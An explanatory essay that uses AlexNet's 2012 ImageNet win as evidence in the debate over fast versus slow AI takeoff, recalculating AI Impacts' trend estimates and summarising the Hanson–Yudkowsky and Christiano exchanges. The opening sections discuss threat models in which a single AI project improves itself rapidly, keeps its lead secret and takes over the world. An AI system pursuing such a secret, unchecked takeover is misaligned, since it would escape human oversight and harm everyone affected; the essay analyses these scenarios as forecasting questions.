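# The 2012 Deep Learning Breakthrough as Evidence in the Debate over Fast and Slow AI Takeoff

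## What is the takeoff debate about, and what happened in 2012?

In writing about AI's future, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or to transforming the world. In a fast takeoff, this happens so quickly that the systems built just before takeoff have had little effect on the world. In a slow or continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems have already had very large effects by the time the strongest ones arrive.

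The difference affects how people can prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the dispute, a gradual takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and bring governments on board, though no single actor controls the outcome; a sudden one gives little warning, and whoever builds the first such AI must already have the theory of how to make it safe.

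Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so people on both sides argue from precedents. One is from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within about two years, most computer vision researchers had switched to its method.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

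Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to build tools that help it build better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 how computers could speed up their own improvement and whose team showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, though it should have pulled far ahead of everyone if a head start on a powerful technology were enough. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

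Yudkowsky thought intelligence was different because it depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and architecture depends mostly on deep insights. He thought an AI would at some point become able to improve itself in a strong and lasting way, with each improvement helping it find the next. He expected a single research project to cross that threshold first, much as the human lineage crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not. The rest of the world would still be working with human brains, which nobody can redesign.

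Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He read Yudkowsky as putting the chance above 10%. The disagreement is large, but neither figure is a confident forecast that this would happen.

Hanson also asked how many deep insights the sudden scenario would require. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective (2 to the 20th power), which Hanson thought was "nowhere near enough" for one project to take over the world. Hanson also saw no such rapid series of insights in the history of AI research, only a few recycled designs in systems that had too little content, meaning the knowledge a mind works with. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, and developers share that content, the whole AI sector could grow very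 quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

Hanson thought historical trends suggested that the world should watch for a transition, lasting several years, to a growth rate a hundred or a thousand times faster. "The real sticking point," Hanson wrote near the end, "seems to be locality." A takeoff is local if a small group achieves and holds it while no one else can match it in time. Four days later, Yudkowsky more or less agreed, saying that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects had kept secrets for two years in the past.

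In the 2011 debate, Hanson allowed that some technologies have sharp thresholds, and gave the example of scanning a human brain and running it as a computer model. Such a model is useless when it is almost right, but as capable as a person once it works. If computing power were cheap at that point, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the best-known defender of the gradual view. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) judged a breakthrough within a small group less likely than a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The worse one would already transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as great as the better one's.

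To make the claim checkable, Christiano tied it to world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects the economy to grow at around 19% for a few years before it reaches 100%, and people would know during those years that something extraordinary was happening. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

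In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky mostly granted the first step, because one can always find something in the development history that looks continuous in hindsight, but rejected the second. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained only a little new technique compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. A forerunner with 95% of the technology may therefore have much less than 10% of the effect. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual track until the world abruptly ended.

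### Continuity, calendar time and locality

"Fast takeoff" has come to cover at least three different claims, and an example can support one of them without touching the others.

Continuity is about the shape of the curve. A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, and a natural way to measure its size is in years of progress at the earlier rate. If an advance that would have taken ten years at the old pace arrives in one, that is a large discontinuity. Christiano's test is meant to assess continuity, but it measures the economy rather than the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the two can follow different curves. Suppose AI accounts for a tiny share of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. When the first one-year doubling of total output begins, total output is only about 50% larger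 than it was four years earlier. Because output has not doubled in those four years, the test classifies the takeoff as "fast", even though the AI sector grew at a steady rate throughout.

Most people take "slow" and "fast" to refer to calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the words that way. In his definitions, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. The forecaster Tom Davidson predicted that AI would progress steadily from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in only about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. *"Slow" takeoff is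 a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff should even finish sooner, because people would use AI for AI research early on, whereas in the abrupt scenario nobody seriously does so until near the end.

Locality is about who has the advantage and for how long. It tends to go with discontinuity, since a sudden jump is an obvious way for one group to get ahead, and Christiano combines the two in his opening contrast. But either can occur without the other. A team might make a sudden leap and publish the method the same month, so that its rivals can do the same. Or a team might improve steadily, only a little faster than its rivals, and with enough time and secrecy end up too far ahead to catch. For Hanson, the whole dispute was about locality, so evidence that AI progress comes in jumps would not by itself have settled it.

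### The contest and the winner

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million photographs, each labeled with one of nearly 22,000 categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released it in 2009, after paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history in the newsletter Understanding AI, says that the release drew little attention and that Li turned ImageNet into a yearly contest to attract more.

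The contest, ILSVRC, began in 2010 and used a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Each team trained a program on labelled photographs and then had it name the main object in photographs it had never seen. The program could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of test images for which none of the five was right. The winning entries in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, a mathematical method of drawing boundaries between categories. The second winner barely improved on the first, and Li began to wonder whether the whole project had been a mistake.

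The 2012 winner was a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a result. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly after each labelled example, in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. Backpropagation, which a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular, calculates these adjustments layer by layer, from the output backwards.

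A convolutional network is a neural network whose structure suits images. Its early layers slide small grids of weights across the image, applying the same grid at every position, so the network does not have to learn to detect a vertical edge separately in each part of the image. Later layers combine edges into textures and parts of objects, and the last ones turn the result into a score for each category. Yann LeCun, a former postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, developed networks of this kind about twenty years before AlexNet, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to read cheques. The networks did badly on larger and more complicated images, and most of the field turned to other methods.

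Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their adviser, Hinton. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s except in size. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, compared with seven layers and 60,000 weights in a network that LeCun described in 1998.

Training a network that large took a different kind of chip. A graphics processor, or GPU, is built to draw the scenes in video games, so it has hundreds of small execution units that work at the same time, while an ordinary processor mostly does its calculations in order. Backpropagation is easy to split into parts that run in parallel. Nvidia had opened its GPUs to non-graphics work in 2006 with a platform called CUDA, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever used two of the company's GTX 580 gaming cards. With 512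 execution units each, the cards trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported that AlexNet achieved a top-5 error of 15.3% in the 2012 ImageNet contest, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. That entry was also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest's training set. Some accounts instead give AlexNet's error as 16.4%, the result of an entry trained only on the pictures the organisers supplied. The 16.4% figure is fairer for comparing methods, and it is still almost ten percentage points below the runner-up's error. How unusual that gap was depends on how fast error rates had been falling before 2012.

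### Why both sides can claim it

Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room at a computer vision conference in Florence that October. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Li recalled that most of her colleagues had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

Yet hardly anything in AlexNet was new. The training method had been well known since 1986, and convolutional networks also dated from the 1980s. Programmers had been able to use GPUs for general work for six years, and its training photographs had been available for three. Researchers had even had a warning in 2009, when Hinton's group trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia graphics cards. Hinton was surprised at how good the results were and told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy the cards.

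The 2008 debate predates these events, but they fit parts of both sides' arguments. Three people with two gaming cards overturned the standard approach of a whole field, which resembles the small project Yudkowsky described. They did it with an old architecture and much more content, using a dataset and chips that other people had made, which fits Hanson's view. The contest results and the methods that vision researchers chose to work on changed sharply, while graphics chips kept getting faster at their usual rate through 2012.

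## How large was the jump compared with earlier progress?

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that AlexNet's 2012 result came three, four or six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on how one plots the error rate. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, so AlexNet did not qualify. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and redoing it shows how much the estimate depends on a single year of earlier progress.

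### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. The gain over the previous record is divided by the average yearly progress up to that record, which gives the number of years the gain would have taken at the old rate. The years that actually passed are then subtracted. Suppose the previous record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress up to then had averaged two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of trend.

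Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as discontinuous. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and a jump of a hundred years or more large, so its threshold for "large" is much higher than in everyday use.

Estimating the rate of progress before AlexNet requires at least two earlier results, and there were exactly two. AI Impacts took them from a table in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest by its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. The best top-5 errors were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. ImageNet's official score sheets match the table where the two overlap, listing 28.191% for the 2010 winner and 16.422% for the AlexNet entry that used only the supplied pictures.

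### The same three numbers on three scales

The contest's best raw error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the 2010–2011 pace, the 2012 drop would have taken 3.9 years (9.4 divided by 2.4), which puts AlexNet 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend.

AI Impacts doubted that the raw error rate was the right measure to plot. Reducing error from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%, but a straight-line trend in the raw rate counts both as equal progress.

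On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional cuts in error count as equal progress, so going from 20% to 10% counts the same as going from 2% to 1%. In base 2, the unit is one halving of the error. The 2011 winner achieved log2(28.2 / 25.8), or 0.128 of a halving, and AlexNet achieved log2(25.8 / 16.4), or 0.654. AlexNet therefore made 5.1 years of progress at the 2011 rate in one year, which put it 4.1 years ahead of that trend.

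The remaining scale is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of images a program classifies per mistake. That number was 3.55 in 2010, 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012. The second gain, 2.22 images, was 6.7 times the first, 0.33, which puts AlexNet 5.7 years ahead. Rounded, the leads on the three scales match the three, four and six years given by AI Impacts.

No program could have passed the ten-year threshold on the raw scale. A perfect one would have removed all 25.8 points of remaining error, worth 10.75 years of progress at the old rate, and so would have been only 9.75 years ahead after subtracting the year that had passed. The finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity in raw error therefore does not distinguish it from a perfect program. Passing was possible on the other two scales, where AlexNet would have needed an error of about 9.7% (logarithmic)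 or 13.3% (reciprocal). Its actual error was about three points above the reciprocal threshold.

### How far the answer moves

AI Impacts had only two earlier contests to work from, so it calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous" and assumes a straight line for simplicity. Its methodology also distinguishes "robust" discontinuities, which break clearly from a well-established trend, from departures from a poorly supported one. By that standard, even a figure above ten years would have been weak evidence of a discontinuity.

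The ratio of the 2012 jump to earlier progress is sensitive to small errors because the whole earlier trend consists of one difference of 2.4 points. Random variation in the test images accounts for an error of about 0.2 points in that difference, given test sets of 100,000 images or more. The larger concerns are that the best score in a young contest depends partly on who happens to enter, and that the organisers changed the task. They replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012 before settling on a fixed list.

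The categories changed between contests, but the organisers later released the correct labels for the 2010 test images, so Krizhevsky and colleagues could test their network on the same photographs as its predecessors. The best 2010 entry had an error rate of 28.2%, the best method published since then 25.7%, and a single AlexNet-type network 17.0%. With only one guess allowed per image, the error rates were 47.1%, 45.7% and 37.5%.

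The table shows the number of years ahead of trend for each choice of inputs. The rows after the first are new calculations using AI Impacts' method, with the results treated as a year apart.

| Inputs | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest results, as AI Impacts used them | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| AlexNet's 15.3% entry, which used extra pictures | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 2010 test images throughout, five guesses | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
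| 2010 test images throughout, one guess | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 2010 contest error one point higher (29.2%) | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 2010 contest error one point lower (27.2%) | 5.7 | 7.6 | 10.1 |

If the gain from 2010 to 2011 had been 1.4 points instead of 2.4, AlexNet would have been slightly more than ten years ahead on one scale. If it had been 3.4 points, AlexNet would have been two to four years ahead. The estimate of three to six years is therefore better read as somewhere between two and ten. The conclusion that the jump was much smaller than a century of progress is robust, since no figure in the table comes close to that.

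### The rivals in 2012

AI Impacts compares each record with the previous one. The jump looks larger when compared with the other entries in the 2012 contest, which still used the older methods.

Without AlexNet, the best error rate in 2012 would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. A team from Oxford and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA followed at 27.0% and 27.1%.

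Part of the reason is that the 2012 images were harder. Krizhevsky and colleagues' single network had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 test images, and a close variant had 18.2% on the 2012 ones. The Xerox and INRIA group's results also suggest this. One of its members, Florent Perronnin, had been on the winning team in 2011. The group reported that its new training procedure was about 2% better than the previous year's, but its 2012 score was still more than a percentage point worse than the 2011 winner's.

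At the pace they were going, the older methods would have taken about ten years to reach AlexNet's error. Their error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or one point a year, and AlexNet's was 9.8 points lower still. The estimate is about 13 years on the logarithmic scale and about 17 on the reciprocal scale. Subtracting 1.2 points from both 2012 scores, as a rough correction for the harder images, lowers the three estimates to about six, eight and eleven years.

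This is the distance between two methods on the same day, which is not the quantity AI Impacts measured. It assumes that everyone using the older method would have kept using it. The claims that AlexNet was a decade ahead of its competitors and that it was four years ahead of trend use different baselines, so the first is not simply an exaggeration and the second is not an understatement.

Similar gaps appeared on two other tests. In the 2012 contest's second task, which also required programs to mark where the object was, AlexNet's error was 34.2%, against 50.0% for the best rival. On a larger ImageNet collection with 10,184 categories, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut the top-5 error from a previous best of 60.9% to 40.9%. Each is a reduction of about a third, close to the 37% by which AlexNet beat the runner-up on the main task. Neither comparison includes a yearly trend, so these gains can't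 be converted into years of progress.

A longer run of earlier results would help more than any of this. The older PASCAL VOC contest had been running since 2005, but it covered only 20 categories, so its scores cannot simply be used to extend the ImageNet trend to earlier years.

### One jump or a steeper slope?

In the year it happens, a one-time jump looks identical to a lasting change in the pace of progress. After a jump, progress returns to its old pace from a higher starting point. Distinguishing the two therefore requires results from later years, which exist for ImageNet.

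The 2013 winner had an error of 11.7%, or 11.2% with outside training data, and the 2014 winner had 6.7%, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which describes the 2014 runner-up. The 2015 winner reached 3.57% by combining networks up to 152 layers deep (He, Zhang and colleagues, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015).

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in points | Cut as a share of the previous error | Images per mistake |
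|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28.0 |

In proportional terms, 2012 looks like the start of a period of faster progress. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, the error would have halved about every 7.8 years. From 2011 to 2015 it halved every 1.4 years on average, more than five times as fast. If progress had returned to the earlier proportional rate after AlexNet, the best error in 2015 would have been about 12.6%, three and a half times the actual figure. The winners of 2014 and 2015 each cut the error by a larger proportion than AlexNet did in 2012.

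In percentage points, 2012 had the largest fall in error. The next largest falls, in 2013 and 2014, were each almost exactly half that size. Error fell by an average of 4.3 points a year over the three years after AlexNet, well above the 2.4 points of 2011. A plot of raw error therefore shows a jump followed by a slope moderately steeper than before. Percentage points are a poor measure of progress by this stage, however, because an error rate that has already fallen to 6.7% can fall by at most another 6.7 points.

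Russakovsky and colleagues, looking at the results up to 2014, describe a steady yearly reduction in error. That is fair for the years from 2012 on, but it leaves out the abrupt change before then, when the proportional cut in error jumped from 9% in 2011 to 36% in 2012.

Yearly contest results can also make progress look more abrupt than it was, because groups publish improvements between contests. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reports that two groups had already reached 4.94% and 4.82% by February 2015, several months before that year's contest. The contest results alone show a single drop from 6.7% to 3.57%.

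AI Impacts treats one discontinuity as a one-off and assumes a faster trend only after two in a row. This convention applies only loosely to ImageNet, because neither the 2012 nor the 2013 gain reached ten years' worth of progress. An observer who used it anyway would have had to wait until the 2013 contest to conclude that the pace had changed. That contest brought another 3.8 years' worth of progress at the old proportional rate. Other fields have also had a jump followed by faster progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists a 1956 airspeed record that was 19 years ahead of trend and began a period in which records rose about eight times as fast.

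Progress can also be measured against human performance. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five volunteers without special training tried the contest's task. Their median error rate was 19%, with a range of 11% to 26%. This small, untimed test is a rough benchmark, but AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat the median. The better of two people who had studied the categories had an error rate of 5.1%, which programs beat in 2015. AI Impacts estimates that image classifiers took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to overtake a trained one.

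The increase in the rate of progress may matter more to the takeoff debate than the size of the first jump. People who expect a fast takeoff can point out that the rate multiplied within a year, with no sign of this in the two earlier contests. People who expect continuous progress can point out that the first jump equalled a few years of earlier progress rather than a century's worth, and that programs took three more years, in public view, to outperform a trained person. The error rates are compatible with both views. They also measure only how well programs sort photographs, so they cannot settle Christiano's question of whether slightly weaker systems will already have transformed the economy.

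However, there was other evidence in 2012 besides the contest record. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their paper that all their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". A reader who believed them already had reason to expect faster progress, a year before the next contest confirmed it.

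## How can steady improvement produce a sudden change in a whole field?

A contest's results cover only the methods people choose to enter. If a new method improves year after year in a few laboratories, and nobody enters it until it has overtaken the established one, the best score will jump in the year of entry even though neither method improved suddenly.

### Two curves and a late entry

The numbers in this table are invented. An established method improves slowly, while a challenger cuts its error by a quarter each year.

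| Error (%) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established method | 28 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| Challenger | 28 | 21 | 16 | 12 |
| Best result if the challenger enters every year | 28 | 21 | 16 | 12 |
| Best result if it first enters in year 3 | 28 | 26 | 16 | 12 |

The crossover is when a faster-improving method becomes as good as the established one, which happens in year 1 of this example. If the challenger's makers enter every year, the best error falls by seven points in year 2, five in year 3 and four in year 4, so observers can roughly predict the next result. If they wait until year 3 to enter, the best error falls by two points, then ten, then four. By AI Impacts' method, the year 3 result would be four years ahead of trend, because ten points is five years of progress at the old pace and it came in one. Yet the challenger itself improved by only five points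 that year, after improving by seven the year before.

The longer the delay between crossover and entry, the bigger the jump. The challenger leads by five points if it first appears in year 2, by nine in year 3 and by twelve in year 4. If both methods improve at constant proportional rates, one can work back from the lead to the delay:

delay in years = ln(established error ÷ challenger's error) ÷ (challenger's rate − established rate)

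Each rate is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the error. In year 3 of the example, the logarithm of 25 ÷ 15.75 is 0.46, and the rates are about 0.29 and 0.06 a year. Dividing 0.46 by the difference between the rates, 0.23, gives the correct answer of two years.

The same calculation gives a rough date for when neural networks overtook the older methods on ImageNet. AlexNet had an error of 16.4% in 2012 against the runner-up's 26.2%, a logarithmic gap of 0.47, and the older methods had been improving by about 0.04 a year on that scale. How fast neural networks were improving on ImageNet before 2012 is unknown, because nobody had entered one. If their error was already falling as fast as the winners' error did from 2012 to 2015, they would have overtaken the older methods one year before AlexNet. At the hypothetical rate, with error falling by a quarter each year, they would have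 done so just under two years before, and at 15% a year, nearly four years before.

If there was a smooth hidden curve, a delay of one or two years is a reasonable guess, though one year is probably too short because many more people worked on these networks after 2012 than before. Four years is probably too long, since the gaming cards that Krizhevsky and Sutskever used went on sale only in November 2010.

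### Christiano's bet

Christiano described this mechanism in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had brought up AI systems that do nothing useful until somebody tells their builders about one missing technique. Christiano replied that this happens to individual projects all the time, but seldom at the frontier, where people have already taken the easy gains. He allowed an exception for a new competitor that is improving faster, which can also produce giant wins. The size of those wins depends on whether people adopt it when it is already a big leap forward or while it is still slightly worse than its predecessor. "I'm betting on the latter," he wrote. He was talking about AI in general and did not mention 2012 there.

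He would have lost if judged on the ImageNet contest alone. AlexNet won by almost ten points and was the first deep neural network entered, so no earlier network had come a close second in 2010 or 2011.

The bet looks better if one follows neural networks rather than the ImageNet contest. They had been in public view for decades, reading cheques well but handling larger pictures badly, so their makers certainly introduced them while they were worse than rival methods. But they were much worse for a long time. Observers would learn most from the period just before the crossover, when the new method is close behind and visibly gaining. The ImageNet results show no such period, so people who wanted a warning had to look at other tasks.

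Earlier in the conversation, Christiano had used a different standard. He said a discontinuity depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be "a really really big deal", and he thought they usually build it somewhat before. That standard considers a new technology's importance to the world, while the bet compares it with its rival. AlexNet arrived late relative to support vector machines but early relative to any large effect on the economy, so it counts against Christiano by the bet's standard and for him by his earlier one.

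### Was the challenger really improving steadily?

The model explains 2012 only if neural networks and the things they depended on had been improving gradually. The evidence of gradual improvement is good for small recognition tasks and computing power, but poor for data.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists a forerunner for each of AlexNet's supposed novelties. Researchers were training convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006. By 2009 one group had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, and by 2010 another had built networks with up to nine hidden layers.

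Some of these networks were already setting records and winning contests. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at a Swiss laboratory used GPUs to train deep networks that beat the previous best results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In 2011 they won contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognising German traffic signs. Their error rate on the traffic signs was 0.56%, close to a third of the best rate anyone else had achieved and lower than that of human volunteers.

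Neural networks were good enough to read digits on cheques in the 1990s, to recognise the 43 categories in the traffic-sign contest in 2011, and to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories of everyday objects in 2012. We would expect this order if a steadily improving method overtook its rivals on easier tasks first. The order is only suggestive, though, because there are just three tasks and different people worked on them.

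Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much computation went into training 123 notable machine-learning systems built between 1952 and 2022. Up to 2010 the amount doubled about every 21 months, roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010 it doubled about every six months, and yearly growth rose from about 1.5-fold to more than fourfold. Growth sped up around the time of AlexNet, but the amount of computation did not suddenly jump. Sevilla and colleagues found "no noticeable discontinuities" between the two periods, and starting the second period in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly altered the result.

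This evidence has two limits. The earlier trend rests on 19 systems spread over almost six decades, with each estimate accurate to within about a factor of two, so a jump worth a few years of progress could easily go unnoticed. Also, because chips did not start improving three times as fast in 2010, much of the later growth must have come from people choosing to spend more on training, partly because deep learning had begun to make this worthwhile. Only the earlier, slower trend can therefore count as a steady cause of the 2012 breakthrough.

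Steady improvement in chips can also produce a sudden jump for a single laboratory. Krizhevsky and Sutskever's graphics cards ran their programs hundreds of times faster. If speed doubles every two years, even a hundredfold gain takes more than 13 years. A group that moved its work to graphics cards therefore gained over a decade of ordinary hardware progress in the time it took to rewrite its programs. The crossover model applies here too, within a single laboratory, because GPUs had been getting better at this kind of arithmetic for years but each group saw the improvement only when it switched.

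Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-wrote the organisers' history of the contest, used AlexNet to argue that progress is gradual in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* (2022). He wrote that LeCun would have recognised AlexNet's design and training method in 1989. He gave most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to those who built Google's image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. He described the work of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton as the "final assembly".

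This is based on an experiment in which Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds; the original had taken three days. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. When he applied techniques developed since 1989, while keeping the network about the same size, the errors fell in several steps to 32. Training the original design on about seven times as many examples reduced them to 54, and combining both changes reduced them to 24. He concluded that doing much better would have required a larger network and therefore a faster computer. But networks could already read digits fairly well in 1989, so the experiment is weaker evidence about large photographs, on which they had failed.

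Krizhevsky and colleagues tested some of AlexNet's parts separately on ImageNet pictures, allowing one guess per image. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error rate by about two percentage points. Halving the number of filters in each convolutional layer, which made the network small enough to train on one graphics card, raised it by 1.7 points. AlexNet beat the best earlier method on the same pictures by 8.2 points, so it would have kept most of its lead after either change.

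The effects of two other ingredients are harder to estimate. One was the ReLU, a unit that passes a positive input on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a trial on smaller pictures, a network of ReLUs reached a set level of training error six times as fast as one with the older, smoothly curving units. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, training it with the older units would have taken about a month instead of five or six days.

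The other ingredient was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at every training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any few of them. The paper reports that AlexNet overfitted substantially without dropout, meaning it learned the training pictures too closely and did worse on new ones. The contest's organisers described dropout as novel, which makes it the most likely candidate for a single new idea that mattered a great deal. But the paper does not give the error rate without dropout, so its effect on the result is unmeasured.

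There is also slight evidence that AlexNet improved in the laboratory before the result became public. The abstract in the conference's online listing gives its errors on the 2010 test pictures as 39.7% with one guess and 18.9% with five, while the paper gives 37.5% and 17.0%. The abstract probably describes an earlier version of the network. If so, one group reduced its five-guess error by 1.9 points between drafts, almost as much as the whole contest had improved from 2010 to 2011.

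The size of image datasets jumped suddenly. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet's, used 19,737 images in 2010. The ImageNet contest that year used 1,461,406, about 74 times as many. Li's team had decided to build a collection far larger than anyone was asking for. According to Understanding AI, a mentor warned her against it, saying, "The trick is to grow with your field." Li and a graduate student calculated that hired undergraduates would take more than 18 years to label the pictures. Using Mechanical Turk reduced that to two years. Karpathy argued that steady improvements elsewhere made ImageNet possible.

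That step alone did not cause the jump. Every team in 2010 and 2011 had the same million pictures, and the support vector machines improved little with a second year of work.

### Was the combination itself the step?

Li has described 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing "converged for the first time". A reader commenting on Understanding AI's history cites the economist Brian Arthur's idea that every new technology is a new combination of existing ones, and concludes that the doubters had been right, because AlexNet's components didn't work until they were combined. If that is true, no weaker version of AlexNet was overtaking support vector machines in 2011, because the parts existed but had not yet been put together into a working system.

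Yudkowsky made a related argument to Christiano about AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said that precedents for its pieces were scattered around the field, but only DeepMind knew how to put so many of them together. He was not discussing AlexNet, which came from two students and their adviser, whereas AlphaFold 2 came from a large company laboratory with rare skills.

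The history supports the combination account. Networks failed on large photographs for well over a decade, with no public sign that they were getting closer to success. In the early 1990s LeCun lacked both the chips to train a network of AlexNet's size and the pictures to train it on, so either one alone would have helped him little. A model in which every input adds a small improvement does not fit that long failure well.

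Steady improvement fits the other evidence better than the idea that the system either works or doesn't. Two of Li's three elements, neural networks and GPUs, had already combined successfully without ImageNet, in the networks that broke the MNIST record in 2010 and won contests in 2011. AlexNet also got worse gradually when its makers removed parts of it. Halving the filters in its convolutional layers raised its top-5 error by only 1.2 percentage points.

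The two accounts are close on timing. All three elements were available together only from late 2010, when the cards came out, and someone combined them less than two years later. That is close to the delay the crossover model gives. The accounts disagree about what a serious attempt would have scored in the 2011 contest. If there was a smooth hidden curve, a smaller or rougher network would have scored around the winner's 25.8%. If the combination itself caused the jump, the attempt would have either failed badly or won easily.

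Nobody entered a smaller version of AlexNet in the 2012 competition, but anyone with a modern graphics card could train copies at a half, a quarter and an eighth of its size, with and without dropout, and see whether the error rises gradually or abruptly as the network shrinks. On present evidence, a gradual rise is more likely near AlexNet's own size, but what happens at much smaller sizes is an open question.

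### Why the field switched within two years

The contest's scores and the number of people using the method are separate curves. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* lists each year's teams and describes their methods, but it gives no exact count of deep networks for 2013 or 2014.

| Year | Teams | Use of deep neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | None |
| 2011 | 4 | None |
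| 2012 | 6 | One team |
| 2013 | 24 | "The vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | 36 | "Almost all" teams |

Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short blog post that plots the results of several contests, comments that new techniques rarely take over so quickly. Part of the reason, as the table shows, is that four times as many teams took part in 2013 as in 2012, and only a handful of them had competed the year before. Much of the apparent switch came from newcomers who had no old method to give up, at least in this contest, and who naturally started with the one that had just won.

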